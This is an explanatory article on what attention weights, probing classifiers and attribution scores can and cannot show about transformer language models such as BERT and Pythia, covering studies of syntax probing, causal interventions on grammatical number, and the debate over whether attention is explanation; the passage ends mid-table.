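# What attention weights, probes and attribution scores can and cannot show about transformer language models

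## What is being read when a researcher looks inside a transformer?

A transformer is a type of neural network that turns text into lists of numbers and computes with them. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017) introduced the design for machine translation, and most language models since then have used it, including BERT and the GPT series. Engineers specify the arithmetic, but it depends on millions or billions of numbers, called parameters, that training adjusts automatically until the model predicts text well. As a result, anyone with a copy of a model can print every number it computes for a sentence and still not know what most of them are for.

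Researchers commonly use three tools to read the numbers inside a transformer. Attention weights record how the model mixes information between words. Probes are small classifiers trained on the model's internal vectors. Attribution scores divide responsibility for an output among the parts of the input. The results look simple, often just a coloured sentence or an accuracy figure, and it is easy to conclude more from them than they support. The conclusions they support depend on the computation the model performs.

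### From a sentence to a prediction

In *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026) trace how Pythia-70m, a small open model that predicts the next word, processes the words "The man I saw yesterday". Because "man" is singular, the sentence can continue grammatically with "is" but not "are".

The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Here each word is one token, and each token has a number in a vocabulary of 50,304 entries ("The" is 510). A lookup table converts that number into a vector, a list of 512 numbers. At this stage the vector for "man" is the same in every sentence. Six successive layers then update all five vectors by adding to them. A token's vector at a given layer is called its representation at that layer.

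Part of each layer consists of attention heads, components that let each token take in information from other tokens. From every token's representation a head computes three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. To update "yesterday", the head multiplies the query of "yesterday" with the key of each available token, entry by entry, and sums the products. A higher sum means a closer match. A function named softmax converts these sums into positive shares that add up to 1, and these shares are the attention weights. The head then adds up the value vectors, each scaled by its weight. For all tokens at once, Vaswani and colleagues write this as

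Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

where the rows of Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values, and d is the length of a key. The division by √d keeps long vectors from producing very large sums, which would make training harder.

Suppose, for example, that the scaled sums for the five tokens are 0, 3, 0, 1 and 0. Softmax raises the constant e to each of these powers and divides each result by their total, which gives "man" a weight of about 0.78, "saw" 0.11 and the other three 0.04 each. The head's output for "yesterday" is the sum of the five value vectors, each multiplied by its weight, so it is mostly the value vector of "man" if the value vectors are of similar size.

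The layer combines the outputs of its heads, passes them through one more matrix and adds the result to the running vector. It also contains a feed-forward network, which processes each token's vector separately and adds its own result. Attention is therefore the only place where information moves from one token to another. After the last layer, the model compares the running vector of the final token, "yesterday", with a vector for each entry in the vocabulary, and another softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities. If the model gives "is" a higher probability than "are" because the subject is singular, some information about the grammatical number of "man" must have reached the vector of "yesterday".

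BERT, which Google released in 2018, uses the same arithmetic but is trained to fill in words blanked out of a text. Its heads can draw on both sides of a blank, and Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) stress in *BERT* that this holds in all layers. A model that predicts the next token could copy the answer if it had access to later tokens, so it sets their attention scores to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes their weights zero. In Pythia-70m, the vector of "man" therefore can't hold any information about "yesterday", which comes later in the sentence, whereas in BERT it can. Because of this difference, a finding about where BERT keeps some piece of information may not carry over to a GPT-style model.

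Much of the evidence on the three tools comes from BERT. Its parameters were public and its size was manageable (the base version has 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers), and the study of it grew into a field known as BERTology. *A Primer in BERTology* (Rogers, Kovaleva and Rumshisky, 2020) surveyed more than 150 studies.

### Attention maps, probes and attribution scores

An attention map displays the weights of one head, usually as a grid or as lines of varying thickness between words. Rogers and colleagues note that these maps are appealing because each weight has a definite meaning in the model's arithmetic. Researchers disagree about whether the weights also show which words mattered for the output.

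To probe a model, a researcher leaves it unchanged, runs it on sentences with known labels and collects its representations. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes the basic idea as training a classifier to predict some linguistic property from these representations. If the classifier succeeds on new sentences, the property can be decoded from the representations.

An attribution score is a number for how much one part of the input contributed to an output. There are several ways to calculate one:

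- A gradient is the rate at which the output changes when an input vector changes by a tiny amount.
- A leave-one-out score is the change in the output after the removal of a single token.

Leave-one-out is a simple case of ablation, which means removing or blanking part of an input or model to see what changes. Gradients take much less computation, but they describe the effects of tiny changes, and a large change need not have a proportional effect. Solinsky and Pakhomov used gradients to search Pythia-70m for features (directions in its vectors) that mark a noun as plural. On one set of sentences, the search found only one of three such features. The two it missed also strongly affected the verb when the researchers set them to full strength.

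Because different methods rank the same tokens differently, researchers need some way of checking a ranking. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a collection of test datasets, use two removal tests. Let p be the probability that the model gives to its original answer:

comprehensiveness = p(whole input) − p(input without the top-ranked tokens)

sufficiency = p(whole input) − p(top-ranked tokens alone)

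If a model's confidence is 90% with the full text, 30% without the highlighted words and 85% with only those words, comprehensiveness is 0.60 and sufficiency is 0.05. A good ranking has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency, but both scores need a baseline for comparison. In a test with film reviews, DeYoung and colleagues averaged the scores over several cut-offs, from the top 1% of tokens to the top 50%. Ranking by gradient gave a comprehensiveness of 0.14, against 0.06 for a random ranking, and a sufficiency of 0.11, against 0.33. The gradient ranking was clearly better than chance, though removing its top-ranked words reduced the model's confidence only modestly.

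### Decodable, used, or decisive

Grammatical number is a convenient test case because grammar determines the right answer and a single verb shows which number the model predicts. For example, a researcher might give BERT the sentence "The author that the teachers admire is happy" with a blank in place of "is". After looking inside the model, the researcher could make three different claims about the number of "author", and each needs its own evidence.

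The weakest claim is that the number is decodable. The evidence is a probe's accuracy on sentences outside its training data, compared with what such a probe could learn without using the model. This shows only that the information is present. Rogers and colleagues quote a warning from Ian Tenney and co-workers, who ran some of the early probing studies, that "the observation of a pattern does not tell us how it is used."

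To claim that the model uses the information, researchers have to change it and see what happens to the verb. Hao and Linzen (2023), in *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, did this with BERT. They trained a probe to separate singular from plural subjects and recorded the direction in vector space that it used to tell them apart. They then erased that direction from the data and trained a new probe on what remained, repeating this to collect up to eight directions. In a test sentence, they altered only the coordinates along these directions, replacing each coordinate λ with λ − αλ. With α = 1, the coordinate becomes zero, which should remove the information and leave BERT guessing, with about half its verbs correct. With α = 2, the coordinate changes sign, and nearly all the verbs should be wrong if the hypothesis is correct.

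Changing every token's vector at layer 8 raised the rate at which BERT chose the wrong verb from 8.3% to 84.6%. The damage was specific, because altering the vectors of words other than nouns and verbs along the same directions did not make BERT worse at predicting those words. Altering them along eight random directions instead raised its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, about 53-fold.

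This is strong evidence of use, but the intervention was large. The largest effect came at α = 5, which changes λ to −4λ, four times as far from zero as its mirror image, −λ. Smaller values gave weaker effects of the same kind. Forcing a vector to an unusual value can produce effects that never occur when the model runs normally. Solinsky and Pakhomov found an example in Pythia-70m, where setting one feature by hand on the last token reliably produced plural verbs. In sentences such as "The man that the dog sees", however, the feature's ordinary values followed the number of "dog", the wrong noun for the main verb. They concluded that the model does not use the feature for agreement in that construction. A claim of use therefore needs both an intervention that works and a check that the information varies in the right way without intervention.

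The most demanding claim is that the subject's number determined this particular output. Hao and Linzen's results show why an average over many sentences cannot establish that. In "The author that the teachers admire is happy", only "author" shows that the subject is singular, and for sentences of this type, changing the subject's vector alone in the early layers reversed nearly all the verbs. In "The author that admires the teachers is happy", the form "admires" also shows that the subject is singular. For sentences of this type, changing the subject's vector had no effect, even when the embedded verb's vector was changed too, because BERT had spread the information over further positions. Someone who knew only that BERT "uses the subject's number" would be wrong about which part of the computation determined the verb in these sentences.

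The claim requires an intervention on the input in question and a stated alternative to the output. A common technique is activation patching, which *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (2025) defines as replacing a component's value in one run of the model with its value from another run. The two runs might use sentences that differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026) patches one attention head at a time to find which heads the verb form depends on.

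Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, reports a similar single-sentence result, obtained by flipping a direction instead of patching. In six models, from GPT-2 Small to the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, one direction in the late layers carries the grammatical number that governs the verb. After the words "The key next to the cabinets", flipping this direction cut the probability of "is" from 0.51 to 0.01 and raised that of "are" from 0.06 to 0.75. This is good evidence that the number carried by the direction settled the choice between "is" and "are". It doesn't explain why the model had put more than half of its probability on those two words.

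A successful flip does not prove that the model depends on the part that was flipped. Schiffman also tested "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". Flipping a small set of directions at the last token reversed the answer in all six models, but removing them left the behaviour largely intact, evidently because the information was also present elsewhere in the models.

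### Faithful and plausible explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two qualities of explanations that people often confuse. An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects how the model arrived at its prediction, and plausible if people find it convincing. It can have either quality without the other.

In three of their four sets of test sentences, Solinsky and Pakhomov found plural marks on nouns but no singular ones. They had started with the guess that, in "The man I saw yesterday", the model marks "man" as singular and passes the mark to the verb. Instead, Pythia-70m seems to treat the singular as the default, and two larger models, Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.1-8b, showed much the same pattern.

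Jacovi and Goldberg write that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. In their example, a judge receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. They also argue that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement, because people who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Better decisions by users are also weak evidence of faithfulness. A system could highlight random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon do better with the highlights, although the highlights have nothing to do with the computation.

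DeYoung and colleagues therefore measure plausibility and faithfulness separately. They test plausibility by comparing highlighted words with passages that human annotators marked, and they test faithfulness with the removal tests. Removal tests assume that the parts of an input contribute independently of one another, an assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg state without endorsing. It may not hold for the sentence with "author" and "admires". If either word is enough to indicate the grammatical number, deleting one of them may change nothing, and a leave-one-out score could be near zero for both.

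Jacovi and Goldberg propose asking how faithful an explanation method is, for which models and tasks, and on what kinds of input. They do not expect any method to always be faithful, because an explanation simplifies the model and will be wrong for some inputs.

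## What did studies of BERT find, and where did they disagree?

Most early studies of BERT looked for grammar. Linguists had already annotated large collections of sentences by hand, such as the Penn Treebank, so researchers could compare what they found inside the model with those annotations. Many used dependency trees, in which every word except one is attached to the word that governs it. In "The chef who ran to the store was out of food", an example from the blog post *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, "chef" is attached to "was" because the chef is the one out of food. "Store" is nearer to "was" in the sentence but further from it in the tree. BERT was trained on raw text without trees, so a match between its internal numbers and a tree would mean that raw text alone had been enough to produce something like grammar.

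### Attention heads that track grammatical relations

Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, treated each of the 144 attention heads in the base version of BERT as a classifier that needs no training. For every word, they took the other word that received the most attention as the head's prediction of that word's grammatical partner. Since word order alone makes some partners easy to predict, they compared the best head for each grammatical relation with the best fixed rule, such as "always pick the next word".

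| Relation | Best head | Best fixed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Determiner ("the") and noun | 94.3% | 51.7% |
| Direct object and verb | 86.8% | 40.0% |
| Passive auxiliary and verb | 82.5% | 40.5% |
| Noun and the noun it modifies | 70.4% | 70.2% |
| Subject and verb | 58.5% | 45.5% |
| All relations together | 34.5% | 26.3% |

The head for direct objects clearly does more than attend to a fixed position, but the head for nouns that modify nouns may not, since always picking the next word works equally well. No single head came close to producing a full parse. Clark and colleagues trained a classifier to combine the weights of all the heads, also using ordinary word vectors, and it attached 77% of words to the right governing word. The grammatical information in the attention weights is therefore spread over many heads.

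BERT's input contains a separator token at the end of each stretch of text, and in layers 6 to 10 more than half of all attention went to separators. An even spread over 128 tokens would have given the two separators about 1/64 between them. Clark and colleagues suggested that a head attends to the separator when its function does not apply, as a way of doing nothing. In the direct-object head, for example, words that were not objects mostly attended to the separator. From layer 5 onwards, the gradients for attention to separators were also very small, so slightly more or less of it would hardly have changed BERT's output. The evidence fit less well with the idea that separators gather information about the whole passage for other heads to read. Separators would then be expected to attend widely, but over 90% of their attention went to separators. Later researchers called such tokens attention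 sinks.

Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*, sorted attention maps into five patterns by shape, using versions of BERT trained further on tasks such as recognising paraphrases. In the vertical pattern, nearly every token attends to the same special tokens, which produces a stripe. In the diagonal pattern, each token attends to its neighbours. A third pattern combines these two, and a fourth has a block for each of two input sentences. The remaining maps are heterogeneous, which means they vary with the input and have no fixed shape. Kovaleva and colleagues thought these were the most likely to reflect grammar or meaning.

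They labelled about 400 maps by hand, trained an image classifier on them and used it to estimate how common each pattern was. Rogers and colleagues, who had all worked on this study, later wrote that fewer than half of the heads show the heterogeneous pattern. But the original estimate varies by task, from 32% for one set of paraphrases to 61% for pairs of Quora questions. These figures are upper limits on the share of heads that track something linguistic, since a head with a heterogeneous pattern may not do so.

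The shape of an attention map is also an uncertain guide to what a head does. When Kovaleva and colleagues searched for heads that link verbs to their subjects, the candidates had diagonal maps. English subjects usually stand close to their verbs, so the maps could not show whether these heads were tracking grammar or just attending to neighbouring words. *Telling BERT's full story* (2020) reports the same five patterns and traces each head's output back to the original input words. By that measure, heads with vertical and diagonal patterns behave much like heterogeneous ones. Earlier layers have already mixed information from different words, so a head that attends to one position may be drawing on many words.

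### A parse tree in the vectors

Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, looked for whole syntax trees in BERT's representations instead of its attention weights. The distance between two words in a tree is the number of links on the path between them, which is 1 for "chef" and "was" and 4 for "store" and "was". Joining every pair of words at distance 1 rebuilds the tree, except for the direction of its links.

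Their hypothesis was that the same distances exist between BERT's vectors once a suitable matrix B has picked out the part of each vector that concerns syntax. For words i and j with vectors hᵢ and hⱼ, the structural probe calculates

d(hᵢ, hⱼ)² = (B(hᵢ − hⱼ))ᵀ (B(hᵢ − hⱼ))

which is the squared length of the difference between the two vectors after multiplication by B. If B turned the difference between "chef" and "was" into the vector (0.6, 0.8), the squared distance would be 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, which is correct. A difference of (2, 0) between "store" and "was" would give 4, also correct. One matrix has to work for all sentences. Hewitt and Manning chose it by minimising the average gap between squared distances and tree distances in annotated sentences, while leaving BERT unchanged. For each new sentence, they then drew the tree that connects all the words with the smallest total distance.

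At layer 15 of BERT-large, which has 24 layers, the probe recovered 82.5% of the links between words in the annotated trees. Joining each word to its neighbour gets 48.9%. The strongest baseline, which used context-free word vectors passed through a network layer with random parameters, reached 59.8%. The probe is itself trained on annotated trees, but if it had simply learned to parse, it should have done well on the random network too. A companion probe, which uses the squared length of each transformed vector to predict how deep a word sits in the tree, identified the word at the top of the tree in about 90% of sentences, against 64% for the best baseline.

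The syntactic part of the vectors was also small. Each vector has 1,024 dimensions, but letting B keep more than 64 or 128 brought no further gain. Hewitt and Manning acknowledged that a more powerful probe would almost certainly parse better, but they chose a simple one to test a narrow claim about geometry. According to the blog post, a probe can show only whether a model encodes something in a form that this probe can extract, not whether the model has learned it.

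### From parts of speech to reference, layer by layer

Before neural networks became standard, language software usually worked in stages. It labelled parts of speech, parsed the sentence, identified who did what to whom, and then identified which expressions referred to the same thing. Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, reported that the information needed for these tasks appears across BERT's layers in much the same order.

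They had two measures. For the first, a probe received a weighted mixture of all the layers and learned the weights during training, so a large weight marks a layer that the probe found useful. For the second, they trained a series of probes, each with access to one more layer than the last. Let Δ(ℓ) be the improvement in score when layer ℓ becomes available. The average layer at which the improvements occur is then

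expected layer = Σ ℓ · Δ(ℓ) / Σ Δ(ℓ)

On both measures, parts of speech came earliest, followed by phrases, dependencies, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing). Syntax was concentrated in a few layers, while information about meaning was spread across nearly all of them.

The order holds only on average. For "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", probes on the early layers classified "toronto" as a place. They reclassified it as an organisation, here a sports team, only after identifying it as the thing being "smoked". In this sentence, the probes identified the word's role in the meaning before its correct type, which is supposedly simpler to determine.

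### Three conflicts and their causes

When Rogers and colleagues compared these studies in 2020, some results conflicted, including those on parts of speech. Liu, Gardner and colleagues (2019), in *Linguistic Knowledge and Transferability of Contextual Representations*, trained a separate linear probe on each layer for a range of tasks. Rogers and colleagues point out that parts of speech were easiest to decode from the middle layers in both sizes of BERT, whereas Tenney and colleagues had placed them in the early layers.

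Rogers and colleagues note that the two studies used different sets of tasks. The studies also defined the location of information differently. Suppose that a probe scores 90% before the first layer, 95% with layer 1, 96% with layer 2 and 96.5% with layer 6, and never improves after that. The expected layer is (1 × 5 + 2 × 1 + 6 × 0.5) / 6.5, or about 1.5, while the best score comes at layer 6, and both numbers are correct. Even the two measures in Tenney and colleagues' own work gave different depths. For many tasks, the biggest improvements in BERT-large came in layers 1 to 7, while the mixing weights were concentrated in layers 9 to 20.

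There is also less room for disagreement about parts of speech than the headline findings suggest, because most words have the same part of speech in nearly every context. Tenney and colleagues found that 89% of the labels were already correct at layer 0, before any attention. Liu and colleagues reached 90.5% on the Penn Treebank with context-free vectors and 97.0% with the best layer of BERT-base. Only the remaining tenth or so of the words can show where BERT uses context to tell parts of speech apart. Researchers who locate a property in a certain layer should therefore report whether a probe first succeeds there or does best there, and how accurate it would be without the model.

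Studies also got different results when they tried to recover syntax trees from BERT. Htut, Phang and colleagues (2019), in *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?*, tried to read trees directly from attention weights. Like Clark and colleagues, they found heads that specialise in particular relations, but no head that parsed whole sentences significantly better than a trivial baseline. Rogers and colleagues add that this was true even when the researchers supplied the top word of each tree. Hewitt and Manning, by contrast, recovered most of the links in the trees from BERT's vectors.

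The contrast between these results comes partly from which part of BERT the researchers examined and partly from how much training their methods used, so it doesn't show that BERT stores syntax in its vectors and not in its attention. Htut and colleagues examined one attention head at a time and trained nothing, while Hewitt and Manning trained a matrix on annotated trees. Clark and colleagues trained a classifier on all the heads at once, and it did far better than any single head. Its 77% is not directly comparable with the structural probe's 82.5%, because it also had to get the direction of each link right. A fair comparison would hold either the part of BERT or the amount of training fixed.

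That help can be considerable. In a test on ELMo, a language model that predates BERT, Liu and colleagues trained probes to predict the label of the phrase three levels above a word in its parse tree. A linear probe was right 67.5% of the time, but a probe that could also combine information across the sentence reached 85.0%. The linear probe's errors were therefore poor evidence that the vectors lacked the information, but the stronger probe's score doesn't show how much that probe worked out itself. Control tasks, which have arbitrary labels, are one way to measure a probe's own contribution. Rogers and colleagues also describe a method that doesn't require training a probe and instead measures how much each word in a sentence affects BERT's prediction of another. Its developers concluded that BERT learns some syntactic structure, but that this structure does not closely resemble the trees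 linguists draw.

The remaining disagreement is about which model captures more syntax. Htut and colleagues used two methods to turn attention weights into grammatical links. One takes the largest weight for each word, and the other finds the tree with the largest total weight. According to Rogers and colleagues, RoBERTa, a retrained variant of BERT, ranked below BERT with one tree-extraction method and above it with another, so the rankings depend on the method as well as the models. A comparison between models is only convincing if it holds across methods, which is why Rogers and colleagues consider a single test insufficient, though most studies used only one.

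### Heads and word order that BERT could do without

Other experiments removed attention heads, and their results raised doubts about how much the heads with grammatical functions matter. Rogers and colleagues report that Voita and co-workers could prune all but a few heads from a translation transformer without a significant loss in performance. Michel and co-workers could reduce most layers to a single head.

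Kovaleva and colleagues ran a similar test on versions of BERT that had been given further training. They disabled a head by making it give every token the same weight, which erases the learned pattern but keeps information flowing. On every task, disabling certain heads improved the score. Disabling the most harmful head raised it by 0.1 to 1.2 percentage points, depending on the task. Disabling all 12 heads in the first layer raised accuracy by 3.2 points on a test of whether one sentence follows from another.

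The same study had found two heads that seemed to link words by meaning. In "He was becoming agitated", both gave "he" a high weight while processing "agitated". Disabling either head did not lower accuracy on any of the tasks, and Kovaleva and colleagues inferred that BERT does not rely on this information for them. The inference is reasonable but not certain, because they had also found that many heads repeat the same patterns, so another head may have provided the same information. Disabling a head can show that the model performs as well without it, but not that the head did nothing in the intact model.

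Rogers and colleagues summarise tests by Ettinger in which BERT's predictions often stayed the same when she shuffled the words, cut the sentences short or removed their subjects and objects. BERT also did badly with negation. Yet other studies had found that it predicts the right form of a verb even in meaningless sentences, and when a clause with a misleading noun separates the verb from its subject.

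Rogers and colleagues suggest that either BERT's knowledge of syntax is incomplete or BERT doesn't need syntax for most of its tasks. They favour the second explanation, partly because extra training in parsing made little difference to performance on other tasks. The second explanation also makes it easier to reconcile Ettinger's tests with the verb experiments. A reader can often guess a missing word from the other words in the sentence, whatever their order, but choosing between "is" and "are" may require finding the subject. An experiment that tests whether BERT uses a property therefore has to include cases in which the right answer depends on that property. The same concern with what BERT relies on led to amnesic probing, which erases a property from the vectors and measures how much worse BERT performs.

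### Grammaticality in larger models

Researchers now study similar questions in models with billions of parameters. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) applies Hewitt and Manning's probe to them, along with an extension that also predicts the direction and type of each link. Two studies from 2026 test whether a model's vectors separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences in general.

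The probability a model gives to a sentence depends on much besides grammar, which limits the obvious alternative of comparing those probabilities. People often make agreement mistakes like "The key to the cabinets are on the table", and a grammatical sentence with an odd meaning may be much rarer.

Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, made damaged copies of 50,000 sentences from newspapers and books by inserting, deleting or shuffling words. They trained a linear probe on the last token's vector to tell the originals from the damaged copies, then tested it on sentences that linguists had written. In BLiMP, a set of sentence pairs that differ in one grammatical detail, the probe on Gemma-2-9B scored the better sentence higher in 88% of pairs, while the probability the model assigned to each sentence was higher for the better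 one in 75%. The probe did better than probability in all six models, which had between 1 and 9 billion parameters, though only barely in OLMo-3-7B.

Probability did better than the probe when both sentences were grammatical but only one was plausible, as with "The actor won the award" and "The actor won the battle". We would expect this if the probe responds mainly to grammar. But the probe did not do better on every kind of grammar. On sentences that omit words, such as a repeated noun, the Gemma probe was right in 74% of pairs and probability in 82%. The probes generally worked best on the middle layers, as syntax probes had on BERT.

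Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, used an even simpler probe on 25 models with 14 million to 14 billion parameters. They subtracted the average vector of ungrammatical sentences from that of grammatical ones to get a direction θ. The probe classes a sentence with vector x as grammatical if θᵀx is greater than zero. They fitted it to examples from linguistics papers and a textbook, then tested it on the 67 parts of BLiMP. They counted a part as a success if the probe beat a probe fitted to shuffled labels by a significant margin of at least 5 percentage points. The success rate ranged from 13.4% in Pythia-14m to 94.0% in Qwen3-14B.

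To check whether the direction just marks likely sentences, Li and Kim fitted probes to improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones. A probe that relied on probability should have fallen to chance, but the largest average drop in any model was 3.2 points. In another test, the signal appeared at the word that makes a sentence ungrammatical but not just before it. However, the direction isn't purely grammatical. About 11% of the probes fitted to grammar also succeeded on contrasts such as true versus false or plausible versus implausible, compared with 56% on grammatical contrasts.

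The two studies disagree about whether a probe is better than probability. On pairs of sentences, Li and Kim found that the probe's lead ranged from −13.4 to +6.9 points and tended to grow with model size, so probability was the better guide in small models. Wang and colleagues found that the probe did better even in Llama-3.2-1B. As with BERT, the score depends on both the model and the method. Li and Kim included much smaller models, which may explain some of the difference. But Wang and colleagues also trained a more flexible probe and chose the best layer for each model, while Li and Kim always used the last layer and a simple difference of averages.

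Both studies provide good evidence that grammaticality is decodable from these models. Li and Kim write that the mechanism that determines which side of the boundary a sentence falls on is still unknown. They leave to future work whether it depends on the model's representation of sentence structure.

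## Do attention weights show which words decided a prediction?

The attention heads that Clark and colleagues studied in BERT track grammatical relations across many sentences. Researchers have also hoped that attention could explain single predictions. They often coloured each word of a text by its attention weight and presented the darkest words as the reason for the output. In 2019 several groups tested whether this practice is justified, and they disagreed.

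Most of their models were simpler than transformers, typically a BiLSTM, which is a recurrent network that reads a text word by word in both directions. It gives each word a vector called a hidden state, which also depends on the surrounding words. A single attention layer then assigns one weight to each hidden state and takes the weighted average. A final layer turns this average into a prediction. A 20-word review therefore has 20 attention weights, and they are applied just before the output. This simple setup gives attention weights a good chance of explaining predictions.

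### Jain and Wallace's three tests

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) trained BiLSTMs on three kinds of task. The first was sorting texts into two classes, such as positive or negative film reviews (IMDb), world or business news (AG News), and hospital notes of patients with or without diabetes. The second was answering questions about a text, and the third was natural language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

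If attention weights are faithful explanations, they argued, the weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions. To check the agreement, they ranked the words of each text by attention weight and by gradient, and compared the two rankings with a statistic called Kendall's τ:

τ = (pairs of words in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

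The rank correlation is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. On IMDb, the mean correlation between attention and gradient rankings was 0.37, so the two put about 68% of word pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. On a task that involved telling hockey posts from baseball posts, the mean was only about 0.1. Leave-one-out scores agreed with attention slightly less than gradients did on IMDb, at about 0.30.

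Gradients have weaknesses too, and Jain and Wallace did not treat them as the truth, but gradients and leave-one-out scores generally agreed with each other much better than either agreed with attention. Jain and Wallace also tried a simpler model that processes each word separately before averaging. Its attention weights had a mean τ of about 0.65 with gradients on IMDb, which suggests that much of the disagreement comes from the recurrent network. By the time the BiLSTM computes its attention weights, the hidden state for "waste" also contains information from other words, so the weight on that state is not a weight on "waste" alone.

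The second test changed only the attention weights. Jain and Wallace shuffled each text's weights 100 times and recorded the median change in the output. One film review contained the phrase "what a waste of time", and its attention map suggested that "waste" was largely responsible for the negative verdict. The model scored the review 0.01 on a scale from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive), and shuffling the weights typically changed this score by only 0.006. Many other texts gave similar results, even when one word had a very large weight. The main exception was the notes of patients with diabetes, where shuffling often changed the prediction greatly. Jain and Wallace suspected that a few words in these notes were nearly conclusive.

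For the third test, they searched for the most different attention map that would leave the prediction almost unchanged. They measured the difference between two maps with the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD), which is 0 for identical maps and about 0.69 for maps that put their weight on entirely different words. In the classification tasks, the search looked for new weights α̃ that

maximise JSD(α̃, α), subject to |prediction with α̃ − prediction with α| ≤ 0.01

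where α is the original set of weights. For many texts, the search found maps close to the maximum difference. In the film review, it moved the attention from "waste" to "was" without changing the score. Jain and Wallace concluded that a map highlighting "waste" is misleading, since a map highlighting "was" fits the same prediction equally well.

### Removing the items with the most attention

Serrano and Smith (2019), working independently, put attention to a less demanding test in *Is Attention Interpretable?*. They asked only whether the weights show which hidden states matter to the rest of the model, and ignored how those states were produced. Their models sorted questions by topic and predicted review ratings, with five or ten possible answers. Some models attended to individual words, and others first to words and then to whole sentences.

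To remove an item, they set its weight in the last attention layer to zero and scaled up the remaining weights so that they still added up to 1. Without this rescaling, the average vector would have shrunk to a size that never occurred in training. Removing the item with the highest weight usually affected the output more than removing a random item, so the weights contain some information. But the effect was often tiny. In the recurrent models that attended to sentences, 84% to 90% of decisions, depending on the dataset, stayed the same both when the top sentence was removed and when a random one was.

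Serrano and Smith then removed items one by one from the top of a ranking until the decision changed. A good ranking should need few removals. They compared the order of the attention weights with a random order and a gradient order, which ranks each weight by how quickly the model's confidence in its decision changes as that weight changes. The attention order often needed fewer removals than the random order, but clearly more than the gradient order. In every model that mixed context into its word vectors, the gradient order changed the decision sooner in at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention order did.

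They also varied how much context the hidden states contained. In models that attended to words, decisions changed after far fewer removals when each hidden state drew only on its nearest neighbours, and after fewer still when it drew on none. In the models without context, attention did about as well as gradients, or better. This agrees with Jain and Wallace's result for their simple model, although the two studies used different tests.

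A recurrent model's attention weights may also have little effect on its predictions because its hidden states are similar to one another. If every hidden state were the same vector, any weights that add up to 1 would produce the same average. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (Bastings and Filippova, 2020) reports that Mohankumar and co-workers found the hidden states of recurrent networks to be very similar. When they trained a network to keep its hidden states more distinct, removing the words with high attention changed its decisions more easily.

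### Wiegreffe and Pinter's replies

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the comparison with gradients convincing but objected to the altered maps. A model learns the parameters that compute its attention weights together with all its other parameters, so it would not produce the weights that a researcher inserts by hand. The search also had a lot of freedom because it treated each text separately. An average IMDb review has 179 tokens, and there are many ways to combine 179 numbers into one score. Finally, they argued that attention may be one of several explanations, so finding another does not make it false.

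*Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) reprints a version of one of Jain and Wallace's own examples, which illustrates the problem. The text is "John travelled to the garden. Sandra travelled to the garden" and the question is "Where is Sandra?" The model attended to the "garden" in Sandra's sentence. When the search moved the attention to the "garden" in John's sentence, the answer barely changed. Both words are "garden", which is the right answer, so there was little reason for the output to change.

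Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests of their own, all on two-way classification with BiLSTMs. To test whether a task needs attention, they first compared models that had to give every word the same weight with models that learned their weights. They measured performance by F1 score, which combines the share of positive cases a model finds with the share of its positive predictions that are right. On AG News, uniform attention scored 0.960 and learned attention 0.964. The scores were 0.879 and 0.902 on IMDb, and 0.706 and 0.775 on the diabetes notes. Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped the two news-style datasets from their later tests, arguing that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it." Shuffled weights that leave an AG News prediction unchanged are therefore weak evidence about attention in general.

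Their second test measured how much attention maps vary when no one deliberately alters them. They trained eight models that differed only in their random starting values. On SST, a set of sentences from film reviews, the maps were similar across models, so a very different map would be unusual. For patients without diabetes, the maps differed a lot even between ordinary models, which makes Jain and Wallace's altered maps for these patients less striking. However, this variation is also a problem for using attention as an explanation. If retraining a model changes the highlighted words but hardly changes its accuracy, those words may not be the reason the text deserves its label, even if each map is faithful to its own model.

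The third test imposed the attention weights from one model on a much simpler classifier, which scores each word without seeing its neighbours. If informative words get higher weights, the simple classifier should perform better. The test compared four sources of weights, including an adversarial model trained to imitate the BiLSTM's predictions with different attention maps.

| Weights given to the simple classifier | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDb |
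|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple classifier itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Taken from the BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Taken from the adversarial model | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

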